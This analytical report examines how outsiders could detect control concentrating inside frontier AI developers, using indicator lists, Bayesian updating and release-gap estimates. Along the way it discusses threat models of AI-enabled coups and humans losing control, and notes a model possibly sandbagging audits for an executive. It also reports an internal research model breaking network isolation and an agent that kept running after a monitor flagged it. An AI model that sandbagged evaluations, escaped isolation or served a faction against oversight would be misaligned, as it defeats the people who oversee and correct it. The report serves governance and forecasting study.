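# Outside indicators that control is concentrating inside an AI developer

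## What it means for control to concentrate inside an AI developer

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each makes a few decisions that matter a great deal to people outside, such as whether to start a very expensive training run, let its own staff use a new model, sell that model, or loosen a safeguard. Internal concentration means that fewer people inside a developer must agree to such decisions, or that fewer can see and use its strongest systems. Outsiders can seldom observe either change directly, but they can observe resignations, share structures and release dates. To interpret these, a forecaster needs a clear idea of what internal concentration is.

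The number of people with access to a model and the number who must agree to its use or release can move in opposite directions. A company might cut the staff with access to its newest model from 2,000 people to 50 while starting to require that two departments approve every use. Another might leave access unchanged but dissolve the committee that approved releases. In each case, control has concentrated by only one measure. The worry is mostly about companies where both numbers fall.

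### Market power and ordinary authority

Much of the argument about concentrated AI power concerns relations between companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), an analysis of human rights in the European Union, covers the few firms that control computing power, cloud services, data, models and distribution, and the conditions they can set for everyone else. Market concentration doesn't determine how many people make decisions inside each firm. Three evenly matched rivals could each answer to one person, while a monopolist could have a stubborn board and a staff with wide access to its models.

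*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state. It distinguishes concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. Davidson and his co-authors expect fewer projects to have the best AI, and fewer people within each project to have access to it. They give three reasons why concentration between projects might increase: training costs are rising, the first company to automate AI research could pull away from its rivals, and governments might merge projects for security. A long lead makes internal concentration matter more, since the few people in charge of the leading project would then control AI that nobody else could match. But Davidson and his co-authors think competition does not remove the danger, because executives could exploit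 their position even if several companies had similar systems.

Chief executives in every industry set budgets, cancel products and overrule subordinates, so doing these things is not in itself internal concentration. The group that approves the most serious decisions at AI developers is also small to begin with. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that these decisions sit with senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for a company's safety rules, and safety committees. A count of six approvers on a given day therefore shows little, and the sign to look for is a drop, such as from six to two.

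Formal authority also differs from practical authority. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson illustrated the difference with heads of state. A leader who wants to grab power has to rely on many other people, and must therefore offer justifications they can accept. Similarly, a chief executive may have the formal authority to order a reckless training run but still need engineers who are willing to carry it out. Organisation charts don't show this dependence, and AI could remove it.

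### Who can act as a check

A check is a person or body, inside or outside the company, that can expose, delay or, in a few cases, block its leaders' decisions.

The board of directors can check the chief executive's power because it appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The strength of that check depends on who picks the directors. At Anthropic, five trustees with no financial interest in the company make up its Long-Term Benefit Trust and can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which covers the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trust does not run daily operations, though, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the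 founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. The company is also using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Shareholders with enough votes can remove directors and pass or reject proposals. Anthropic's public shareholders will not have enough, because a separate company whose members are seven of the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, leaving 49.9% for the public (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). A majority of the seven decides how that share votes, so four people are enough (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). An outsider can see from this how few people hold the votes, but it would count as internal concentration only if more people had shared that power before.

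Business partners supply money, computing power and customers, and could slow a company down by withholding them. Their votes may count for little. At Anthropic, for example, strategic partners hold mostly shares that carry no vote except where the law requires one. Any influence such partners have must then come from contracts.

Safety teams test models, write up the risks and monitor how AI agents behave inside the company. They can delay a release if the company's rules require their assessment first. But they work for the executives they are supposed to restrain, and they have more material than they can review. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic look at about 50 transcripts of AI activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. Researchers and engineers elsewhere in the company have no formal say over releases, but they can refuse work, warn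 outsiders or leave for a rival.

Regulators in the United States can mostly just expose problems. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to produce transparency reports and safety frameworks (published rules on which model abilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides). Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have committed to sharing safety reports with its AI Office. Federal bills such as the FRONTIER Act would go further and give a cabinet secretary emergency powers, but they remain proposals. The press can only expose problems, and it depends on somebody talking or a document becoming public. It sometimes reports changes before official documents confirm them, as when Reuters reported the founders' voting company at Anthropic in September 2026, a month before the filing.

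### How control could narrow within a company

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from April 2025, when many people could use frontier models. Employees had "helpful-only" versions, which have few of the safety guardrails that make a public model refuse requests, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. They expect two developments to end this broad access.

Control can concentrate through tighter access to the company's models. As models surpass human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computer systems or planning strategy, a developer has good reason to keep them from the public and then from most of its own staff. The chief executive may be able to avoid these restrictions. He or she could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, arguing that it raises productivity or reduces legal liability, and employees would struggle to prevent this. Senior people also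 have a lot of influence over computing power and could direct more of it to their own projects. The result is an access gap, the difference between what leaders and everyone else at the company can do with its models.

The other development is that AI replaces researchers. A developer today has to let many researchers use its best models because they do the work that produces the next one. Once AI systems can do that work, the developer no longer has that reason to give people access, and perhaps only a few senior leaders keep it, at the head of a very large AI workforce. Those leaders also no longer depend on researchers, which used to restrain them. Forethought's report illustrates this with an invented company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want the system to refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones. Management successfully argues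 that this would harm productivity, and the system ends up willing to carry out instructions that are unethical but legal, including some that could later help a leader seize power. This could happen without anyone in the story planning it, because companies restrict access for security reasons and replace researchers to reduce costs.

If an AI company's researchers were gone, its leaders could hide what its systems can do. While hundreds of researchers use a model every day, any one of them could tell a regulator about its abilities. Without them, only the leaders would know. In April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. Outside testing might not reveal those abilities either, because a model that secretly served one executive could deliberately do badly when an auditor examined it.

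The legal part of this argument is partly out of date. In addition to the state laws and the European code, some provisions of the EU's AI Act seem to cover a company's own use of its models, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing reporting rules either inadequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify what the company must report. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best systems for internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes uses that are too valuable or too risky to offer to customers, such as speeding up AI research itself. This supports the prediction about access without assuming an ambitious executive.

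The prediction about researchers has come partly true. AI systems now write most of the code at leading developers and lead a growing share of research, but Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have delegated decision-making the least, and that people still set the general direction and approve the consequential steps. They also describe a different outcome of the same process, in which companies delegate those approvals too and no human remains involved. Leaders who approve whatever their AI systems propose would look very powerful from outside but might control little.

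Later papers repeat the claim that automation puts control in fewer hands, but this is weaker support than it looks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Davidson and his co-authors for it, and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Nobody has observed the whole sequence at a real company. The argument is a forecast about AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and it depends on each step being plausible.

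*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows what the end state might look like. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the American field, and by September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher that is better than any human, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on, humans lose control, and AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government combines the leading projects to give OpenBrain more resources, and outside researchers help make its systems safe. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that answers to an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials, which gives the committee's members power over the fate of humanity.

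So in the better ending, control narrows to a committee meant to provide oversight. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they tried to predict accurately and that they recommend neither ending. Their assumption about OpenBrain's lead already looks doubtful. A follow-up scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. This changes the picture of competition between companies but doesn't settle who makes the decisions inside each one.

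### The case for tight control

There are good reasons to limit control to a few people. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and whoever copies them has the model. A foreign agency could bribe, deceive or hack any employee who has access to them. Davidson and his co-authors accept much of this. They want the public to have most AI abilities, but they would give powerful hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and they grant that a single project might protect its weights better than several competing ones.

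One person with the authority to stop an AI agent's run is also likely to act faster than a committee, and agents can do a lot of damage in a few hours. Pistillo and colleagues recount an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's account, as they quote it, does not explain the delay, so there is no basis for blaming it on too many approvals. Clear authority helps afterwards too, because people outside can hold a named person responsible. Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to list the decisions they reserve for human authorisation, and to test whether the people who authorise them use their own judgment.

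Founder control has a similar defence. Anthropic says that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their majority of the votes protects them from investors who might prefer faster growth to more caution. This defence depends entirely on the founders, since outside shareholders cannot outvote them if they are wrong.

The scarcity of researchers is another source of reassurance. Very few people know how to train frontier models, and rivals compete to hire them, which gives them unusual power over their employers. In November 2023, a staff revolt helped to reinstate the chief executive whom OpenAI's board had dismissed. No leader can do without these researchers while they remain scarce. But their power did not help the board in that case, and it would weaken as AI took over their work.

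*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend on accountability and on whether anyone can contest a decision. Security, speed and responsibility justify limiting access to a few people, but they do not justify unmonitored use by executives. Davidson and his co-authors want security measures that hold against even the most senior insiders. Because limited access can be justified, a forecaster can find real evidence of narrowing control at a company that is behaving prudently.

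### Six kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence are open to outsiders, and each might bear on whether control is narrowing:

- The gap between internal and released models matters because a company that keeps its strongest system to itself for longer leaves more power with whoever may use it there.
- Departures and dismissals of safety staff remove people who could object, and some of them may leave because objecting has stopped working.
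- Changes in boards, voting rights and safety rules can alter, sometimes overnight, whose agreement a decision requires.
- Headcount bears on the question because a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could refuse, notice or speak out.
- The allocation of computing power determines which projects go ahead, so a shift towards projects that a few leaders run would move control even if every job title stayed the same.
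- Disclosure matters because leaders who want to act unobserved have a reason to publish less, and regulators, journalists and investors can do little about what they do not know.

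## How an outside sign can count as evidence

Each of the six kinds of evidence has innocent explanations. Safety researchers leave for better-paid jobs, boards replace members who retire, and a company may hold back a new model for months to finish testing it. An outsider who treats every such event as a warning will usually be wrong, but ignoring them all means learning nothing until the change is complete. Intelligence agencies have the same problem with foreign governments, and they handle it by deciding in advance which observable events would matter and then watching for those.

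### Lists of signs in intelligence and planning

During the Cold War, American analysts kept lists of what the Soviet Union would probably do before it attacked. They looked for movements of supplies, changes of command and unusual troop deployments, according to The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*, and from 1954 a National Indications Center maintained such lists. The CIA's manual of analytic methods, *A Tradecraft Primer*, calls this technique "indicators or signposts of change". The analyst writes down several competing hypotheses and the events she would expect to see if each were true. She regularly marks what has changed on the lists and judges from the pattern which hypothesis is most likely. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a short guide to the method, adds that it can make disagreements less heated, because colleagues argue about shared criteria instead of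 each other's conclusions.

*A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), published by the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency, gives another reason to use the technique, warning that analysts who follow one subject for years may miss the significance of small changes. People who watch AI companies could easily make the same mistake, because access, votes and staffing can each shift a little at a time. The agency also tells analysts to phrase the question carefully, and gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of one that assumes its answer. "Who is taking over this company?" has the same fault, which an analyst could avoid by asking "How many people must agree before it releases a model?"

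Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides, defines an indicator strictly, as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing in question were happening. One of its sample lists gives signs that a single gang has come to dominate an area. Some are obvious, such as graffiti mostly from one gang, or shopkeepers who all pay protection money to the same people. But the list also includes a fall in reports of violence between gangs, presumably because the dominant gang has no rivals left to fight. Similarly, public quarrels among a company's leaders show that somebody can still object, and if the quarrels stop, the objectors may have either been persuaded or lost.

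James Dewar used signposts in planning. His method, which RAND's *Assumption Based Planning* says the research organisation developed mainly for the US Army, identifies the assumptions that a plan depends on most and that events could most easily overturn. A signpost is an event or threshold which shows that one of these assumptions has failed, or is close to failing, and that the planners need to act. Dewar's running example in *Assumption-Based Planning* is a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, so a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner is a signpost.

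For an AI company, this method starts with the assumptions outsiders rely on. A legislator might assume that a company's researchers would speak out if its leaders did something reckless. That assumption holds only if the researchers can still see the strongest models, so a cut in their access would be a signpost. Dewar also asks planners to prepare "shaping" actions, which help an assumption to hold, and "hedging" actions, which prepare for its failure. Legal protection for employees who report problems would be a shaping action, and requiring the company to report directly to a regulator would be a hedging action.

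Nobody appears to have published a test of whether analysts who use indicator lists judge better than analysts who don't. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, report that none of the agencies they asked routinely measured how such techniques affected the quality of its analysis. The few experiments they found were old, had mixed results and tested methods other than indicator lists. In one, from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one trial and did little in another. In a 2004 experiment, a method for weighing competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs), but only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

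In his doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) evaluated 12 techniques, partly through a systematic review of existing research. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: weighing competing hypotheses, brainstorming and appointing a devil's advocate. Indicator lists were not among them. The support for appointing a devil's advocate is contested, since Artner et al. cite studies in which having one sometimes left people more confident in the view they already held.

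Dewar admits it is hard to measure how many surprises his method has prevented, so he offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The company agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

So the argument for indicator lists rests mostly on plausibility. A forecaster who writes a list commits to a standard before the news arrives, which makes it harder to explain the news away or to read too much into it. That is a reason to use a list, but we can't infer from it how accurate the resulting judgments will be.

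### Who has proposed signs to watch

Several researchers have proposed things to watch in or around AI companies, though few of them were asking exactly how many people are in control. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, discussed warning signs in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (July 2025). The institute titled that part "Risk indicators to watch for AI-enabled coups".

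One of his indicators is how much the public, the courts and Congress can see of how companies and the executive branch use dangerous AI abilities, such as weapons design, though he doubts that this information should be fully public. Another is whether anyone would notice an attempt to make military AI systems loyal to one person, now that AI companies work with military contractors. He would also track the usual measures of a democracy's health, including fair elections, press freedom, censorship and surveillance, according to the transcript of Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

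Davidson was talking about the seizure of a country, and concentration of control inside a company is itself a warning sign of that. Forethought's report lists it among the risk factors for a coup.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source intelligence (gathered from publicly available material). It lists 12 observable traces and rates each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Most concern the behaviour of AI systems, but one consists of procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which could also reveal a change in who runs an institution. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics for how much of a company's research AI carries out. Charnock and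 colleagues have drawn up a table on disclosure.

### How much one sign should change a forecast

A list of signs doesn't settle how far a forecaster should change her mind when one of them appears. Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability for updating a belief on new evidence, does. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

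posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that concentration is rising are the odds before the sign appeared, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if concentration is rising, divided by the probability of seeing it if concentration is not rising.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that control is concentrating at a certain company. She then sees a sign that appears at 60% of companies where control is concentrating and at 30% of companies where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 30, or 2, which doubles the odds to 2 to 9 and raises the probability to 2/11, or about 18%.

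Suppose control is concentrating at 10 of 100 similar AI developers, and 6 of those 10 show an outside sign. Of the other 90, 27 show it too. Control is therefore concentrating at 6 of the 33 companies with the sign, or about 18%, compared with 10% of all 100. A forecaster who sees the sign is right to become more worried, but would be wrong to say that control is probably concentrating.

A sign that fails to appear is evidence as well, and Bayes' rule handles it in the same way. These three invented signs all start from the same 10%:

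| Illustrative sign | Frequency where control is concentrating | Frequency where it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the sign appears | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% | 6% |
| Rare | 10% | 1% | 10 | 53% | 9% |
| Irrelevant | 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The rare sign is a strong warning when it appears, but its absence is almost no reassurance, because most companies where control is concentrating would not show it. Pherson Associates' strict definition fits such signs. Forecasters who watch only for them will raise few false alarms but miss most real cases.

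Two people who agree on how strong a sign is can still disagree about the company, because the starting probability matters as much as the sign. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who started at 1% should move to about 2%, and someone who started at 30% should move to about 46%.

Much of what Davidson lists affects the probability a forecaster starts with, before she looks at any particular company. If no law requires companies to reveal how they use their strongest models internally, control can concentrate more easily at all of them, so she has reason to start with a higher probability for each. But the lack of a law doesn't help her judge which companies are more likely to be concentrating control.

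Davidson's estimates work in a similar way. He guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10%, and that the risk would be around 2% on existing political trends without AI. (His 10% is unrelated to the 10% in the example.) He said that much of his worry came from expecting rapid AI progress and weak limits on companies and the president, and less of it from the indicators.

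### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator can fail in several ways, so it helps to assess each one's likelihood ratio, base rate, and lead time, as well as whether outsiders can observe it and how easily the company can fake or hide it.

The likelihood ratio depends on the alternative explanations for a sign. Pherson Associates has a simple technique for comparing them, called the Indicators Validator. Analysts draw a table with a column for each scenario and a row for each sign, and rate how likely the sign is to appear in each scenario, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". They then drop the signs that fit several scenarios about equally well. For an AI company, the scenarios might be that leaders are removing checks on themselves, that the company has tightened security after an attempted theft, or that it is short of money. A cut in the number of staff who can use the newest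 model would be likely in the first two scenarios, so it does little to distinguish them. If the cut left executives free to use the model without monitoring, it would fit the first scenario much better.

A sign's base rate, or how often it happens in the ordinary course of business, limits how high its likelihood ratio can be. If something happens in a given year at half of the companies where control is not concentrating, the ratio can't be higher than 2, even if it happens at every company where control is concentrating. If it happens at only 5% of ordinary companies, the ratio could be as high as 20. The base rate depends on the size of the company and the length of the period. A company with 5,000 employees and a yearly turnover of 10% loses 500 people a year, and some of them will work on safety.

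An article in HSToday, which covers homeland security, argues that analysts often present activity that merely looks suspicious as a known precursor of some outcome. It reserves the word "indicator" for activity that has been back-tested, meaning checked against past cases. A forecaster who has read ten stories about resignations before a scandal should therefore also find out how many resignations were not followed by a scandal.

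Lead time is the time between a sign becoming visible and the outcome. It has to be long enough for somebody to respond. The morning forecast in Dewar's example leaves time to move the dinner indoors. A journalist can respond within days, but a legislature may need years. Early signs also tend to be weaker, because more can happen between the sign and the outcome.

The scholar James Wirtz observes that policymakers and the public now expect intelligence analysts to predict who will act, where, how and when, early enough to stop them. Analysts sometimes manage this, as when US naval intelligence predicted the Japanese attack on Midway. But a change in a company's voting rules or staffing will seldom support more than a general warning that the risk has gone up.

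AI could also shorten lead times. In an interview, Davidson described a five-year sequence that he thought nobody could rule out: companies automate AI research within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure of power or a slide away from democracy follows a year after that. At that speed, a sign that appeared only in annual reports might give one warning between each step and the next.

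The sign also has to be visible to outsiders. Users scrutinize a publicly released model, and companies often respond to the problems users find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal use produces no such signals, and that information gets out only when the company chooses to release it.

The most revealing signs are often the hardest for outsiders to observe. Bollinger and colleagues rate unexpected external connections by an AI system high for detection value but low for feasibility, though feasibility would be high if regulators had access to the data. They rate procurement records and filings high for feasibility but only medium for detection value. However, two of their 12 traces score high on both, including transcripts in which users report an AI system's manipulative or disobedient behaviour.

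News reports and leaks need a further check. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells analysts to judge a source separately from the information it provides, because an excellent source may pass on third-hand claims and say so. Likewise, when a careful newspaper reports an anonymous person's claim about a boardroom dispute, the claim is only as reliable as that person's knowledge of the dispute.

It matters how easily a company can fake or hide a sign, because the company may be watching the people who monitor it. "Targets learn your indicators and adapt", Pherson Associates warns. Bollinger and colleagues give their lowest detection value to activity at an inhuman pace, such as code changes that continue for days without a break, because it is easy to mimic. An executive who wants to look accountable can also easily set up a safety committee, fill it with subordinates and ignore its advice.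 He gives up much more by giving outsiders the votes to remove him, so a change like that is better evidence.

Hiding information can be just as easy. A company can stop publishing a staff count without breaking any promise, whereas a false statement in a stock market filing exposes it to lawsuits and prosecution. A sign can also become less useful without any intent to deceive. If journalists start counting the members of safety teams, managers have a reason to move people into those teams on paper, which makes the count less informative.

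### The lack of cases to score against

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days can test whether her forecasts are well calibrated by checking whether it rained on about one in ten of those days. Nobody can do this for signs of internal concentration, because there is no confirmed case of extreme concentration at a frontier AI developer. The example used 60% for how often a sign appears at companies where control is concentrating, but no data exist to estimate that rate for real signs.

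The other number, how often the sign appears at companies where control is not concentrating, is also hard to estimate. There are only a few frontier developers, and they compete for the same staff in the same years, so a departure from one is often a hire for another. A company where nothing has come to light may have hidden the change. If forecasters count hidden cases as companies where control did not concentrate, a good sign will look worse than it is, because some of its apparent false alarms were correct. If a sign prompts a regulator to step in and control never concentrates as a result, the record will also show a false alarm.

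Small errors in these guesses matter. If the true frequencies in the example were 50% and 40% instead of 60% and 30%, the probability would rise only from 10% to about 12%. If they were 70% and 20%, it would rise to 28%. Two careful people could easily differ by that much about a real sign, and there is no record to check their guesses against.

Bollinger and colleagues face the same problem with escaped AI systems. They describe their methods as exploratory because there has been no confirmed incident to validate them against. Their feasibility and value ratings are expert opinion.

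So a forecaster has to argue for an indicator's reliability in other ways. One is to explain step by step how rising concentration would produce the sign, then do the same for every innocent cause she can think of. This works even for unprecedented events, but a story can easily seem convincing just because it is detailed.

The other is to look at different kinds of organisation, such as companies whose founders hold most of the votes, or governments whose leaders have removed the limits on their own power. There are enough of these to count how often a sign appeared and what followed. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA assessment that built its indicators for the spread of a form of instability in this way, using statistical modelling and academic case studies. They warn that historical precedents may not signal a break with the past. They also praise a paper on negotiations that used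 29 historical cases, for setting out the differences from the present as carefully as the similarities.

A major difference between AI companies and the precedents is that AI could end leaders' dependence on other people. Many familiar signs of a struggle for control, such as concessions, purges and mass resignations, come from that dependence and might never appear without it. The precedents would then be most reliable for partial concentration at a company that still depends on its staff, and least reliable for the extreme case in which leaders no longer need other people.

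Forecasters can still test some of the steps between an outside sign and concentrated control. For example, one might predict that companies that drop an approval requirement for internal use will, within a year, use new models internally for longer before releasing them. Dates and published safety rules would show whether the prediction was right. Enough such predictions would show which steps hold up, years before anyone had an extreme case to study.

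## The gap between internal and released models

AI developers normally use a new model themselves before they sell it. The release gap is the difference, in time or ability, between a developer's best internal model and the best one the public can use. Only the access gap, which is between a company's leaders and its other staff, is internal concentration. If 2,000 employees can all use a model that the public won't see for a year, the model gives the company a big advantage over its rivals but gives the chief executive none over the engineers.

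The release gap still matters because it limits how large the access gap can be. Employees can always use the public model, so leaders can't be further ahead of their staff than the company is ahead of the public. If the best internal model is two years ahead of the public one, leaders could be up to two years ahead of a junior engineer, though she may well be using the same model. The limit applies only to what the models can do, so leaders could still run far more copies of a model than anyone else, or use it without monitoring.

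A wide gap between internal and released models also makes it easier for a company to hide unequal access among its employees. If it cut the number of employees with access to an unreleased model from 2,000 to 20, no customer would notice, because customers never had the model.

A release gap by itself is almost no evidence that control is concentrating. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. A sign that appears at every developer, whether or not control is concentrating there, has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Any evidence has to come from a change in the size of the gap, or from the reasons for it.

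### Estimating the release gap from outside

The simplest method is to compare the date a company started using a model with the date it announced the model. These dates often appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and the tests it ran. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding security flaws in software, on 7 April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model for at least six weeks by then, which means since 24 February at the latest.

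Six weeks is only one of several defensible answers. In April, Anthropic offered the model only to some partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* notes that, according to the company's own announcement, many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. The public got a successor, Claude Fable 5, whose system card Anthropic issued on 9 June, about 15 weeks after 24 February. So the gap was less than six weeks for some partners and about 15 weeks for the public.

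The size of the gap also depends on which models a company counts as internal. Meta counts only models available exclusively to its own personnel, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. By that definition, Mythos Preview stopped being internal when the first partner got access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. A forecaster comparing two companies' figures needs to check that both use the same definition.

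Company statements can reveal models that have no release date. In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic described two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 is the stronger, and staff use it heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it. The report covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Model 2 was therefore probably in use by then, a month before outsiders heard of it.

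Model 2 also shows why the gaps in time and ability need separate estimates. Its time gap has no end date, but its ability gap over Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic offered outsiders, looked modest. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks and a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A company that never releases a model isn't necessarily far ahead of the public, since its next release may match the one it kept internal.

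Companies sometimes publish results from models they have not released, and the best examples are in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof might contain errors. Seven weeks later, Madison Mills still described the model as unreleased in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

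Anthropic's results give some idea of the pace. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 10 August 2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros in question satisfy the conjecture, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he had a full proof, produced with Claude's help. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that a research scientist at MIT checked the proof on his own computer, but that the claim still awaited independent verification. According to Mills,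 Alpöge also used an unreleased research version of Claude.

Such results show that a model with a certain ability existed by a certain date. They are less useful for judging the overall gap, because the company chooses what to publish and presumably leaves out the failures. Skill at mathematics also doesn't show how good a model is at planning strategy or breaking into computers.

Once a model comes out, a forecaster can also estimate how far ahead the company was by comparing the model's benchmark score at release with the best public score on the day the company first used it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company began using its new model in February, when the best public model scored 50 and public scores were rising by 5 points a month. If the new model scores 65 on its release in April, the company was about three months ahead of the public in February.

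This estimate could be too high or too low. The company may have kept training the model between February and April, in which case three months is too high. Charnock and colleagues note that internal systems, unlike most product releases, can change continuously through extra training. The estimate is too low if the test is too easy, because two models of different ability can both score near the maximum. When discussing Model 2, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete tests no longer register increases in ability (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

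Employees have also described the gap to reporters. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her report of 24 November gives no scores or dates for these models, but it describes a much bigger gap than Anthropic did in August. The gap may have grown since July, or the sources may have been describing newer models based on a few startling results. The number of sources makes the claim hard to dismiss, but many of them may have heard the same stories in the same meetings.

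Direct testing by outsiders would settle much of this. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies could withdraw without anyone being told and could redact non-public information about themselves. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These terms probably persuaded the four rivals to take part, but they make the report a poor source for ranking the companies' release gaps. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

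### Fuller versions for selected users

Developers now have options between keeping a model internal and releasing it to everyone. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. OpenAI has similar arrangements for GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind.

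With these models, ordinary customers get much less capability than the company's staff in some fields, such as hacking, and the same capability in others. Invited organisations may get almost the same capability as staff in every field.

If dozens of invited software companies and banks have tried the full version of a model, a few executives can no longer keep its abilities secret. But the developer picks these users and can drop them, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. They also see only the versions it offers, so a security firm with access to Mythos 5 would have learned nothing about Model 2 until Anthropic disclosed it.

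### Why companies hold models back

Companies most often cite safety testing as the explanation, and in some cases the evidence for it is good. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits. One way to check such an explanation is to see whether the company also restricted its own use, as OpenAI did, at least for a while. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through the barriers meant to isolate it from the network, unwire.hk (2026) reports. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already given safety and security reasons for slowing down. A company that only wanted to keep a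 powerful tool to itself would have had little reason to stop training and testing its own models.

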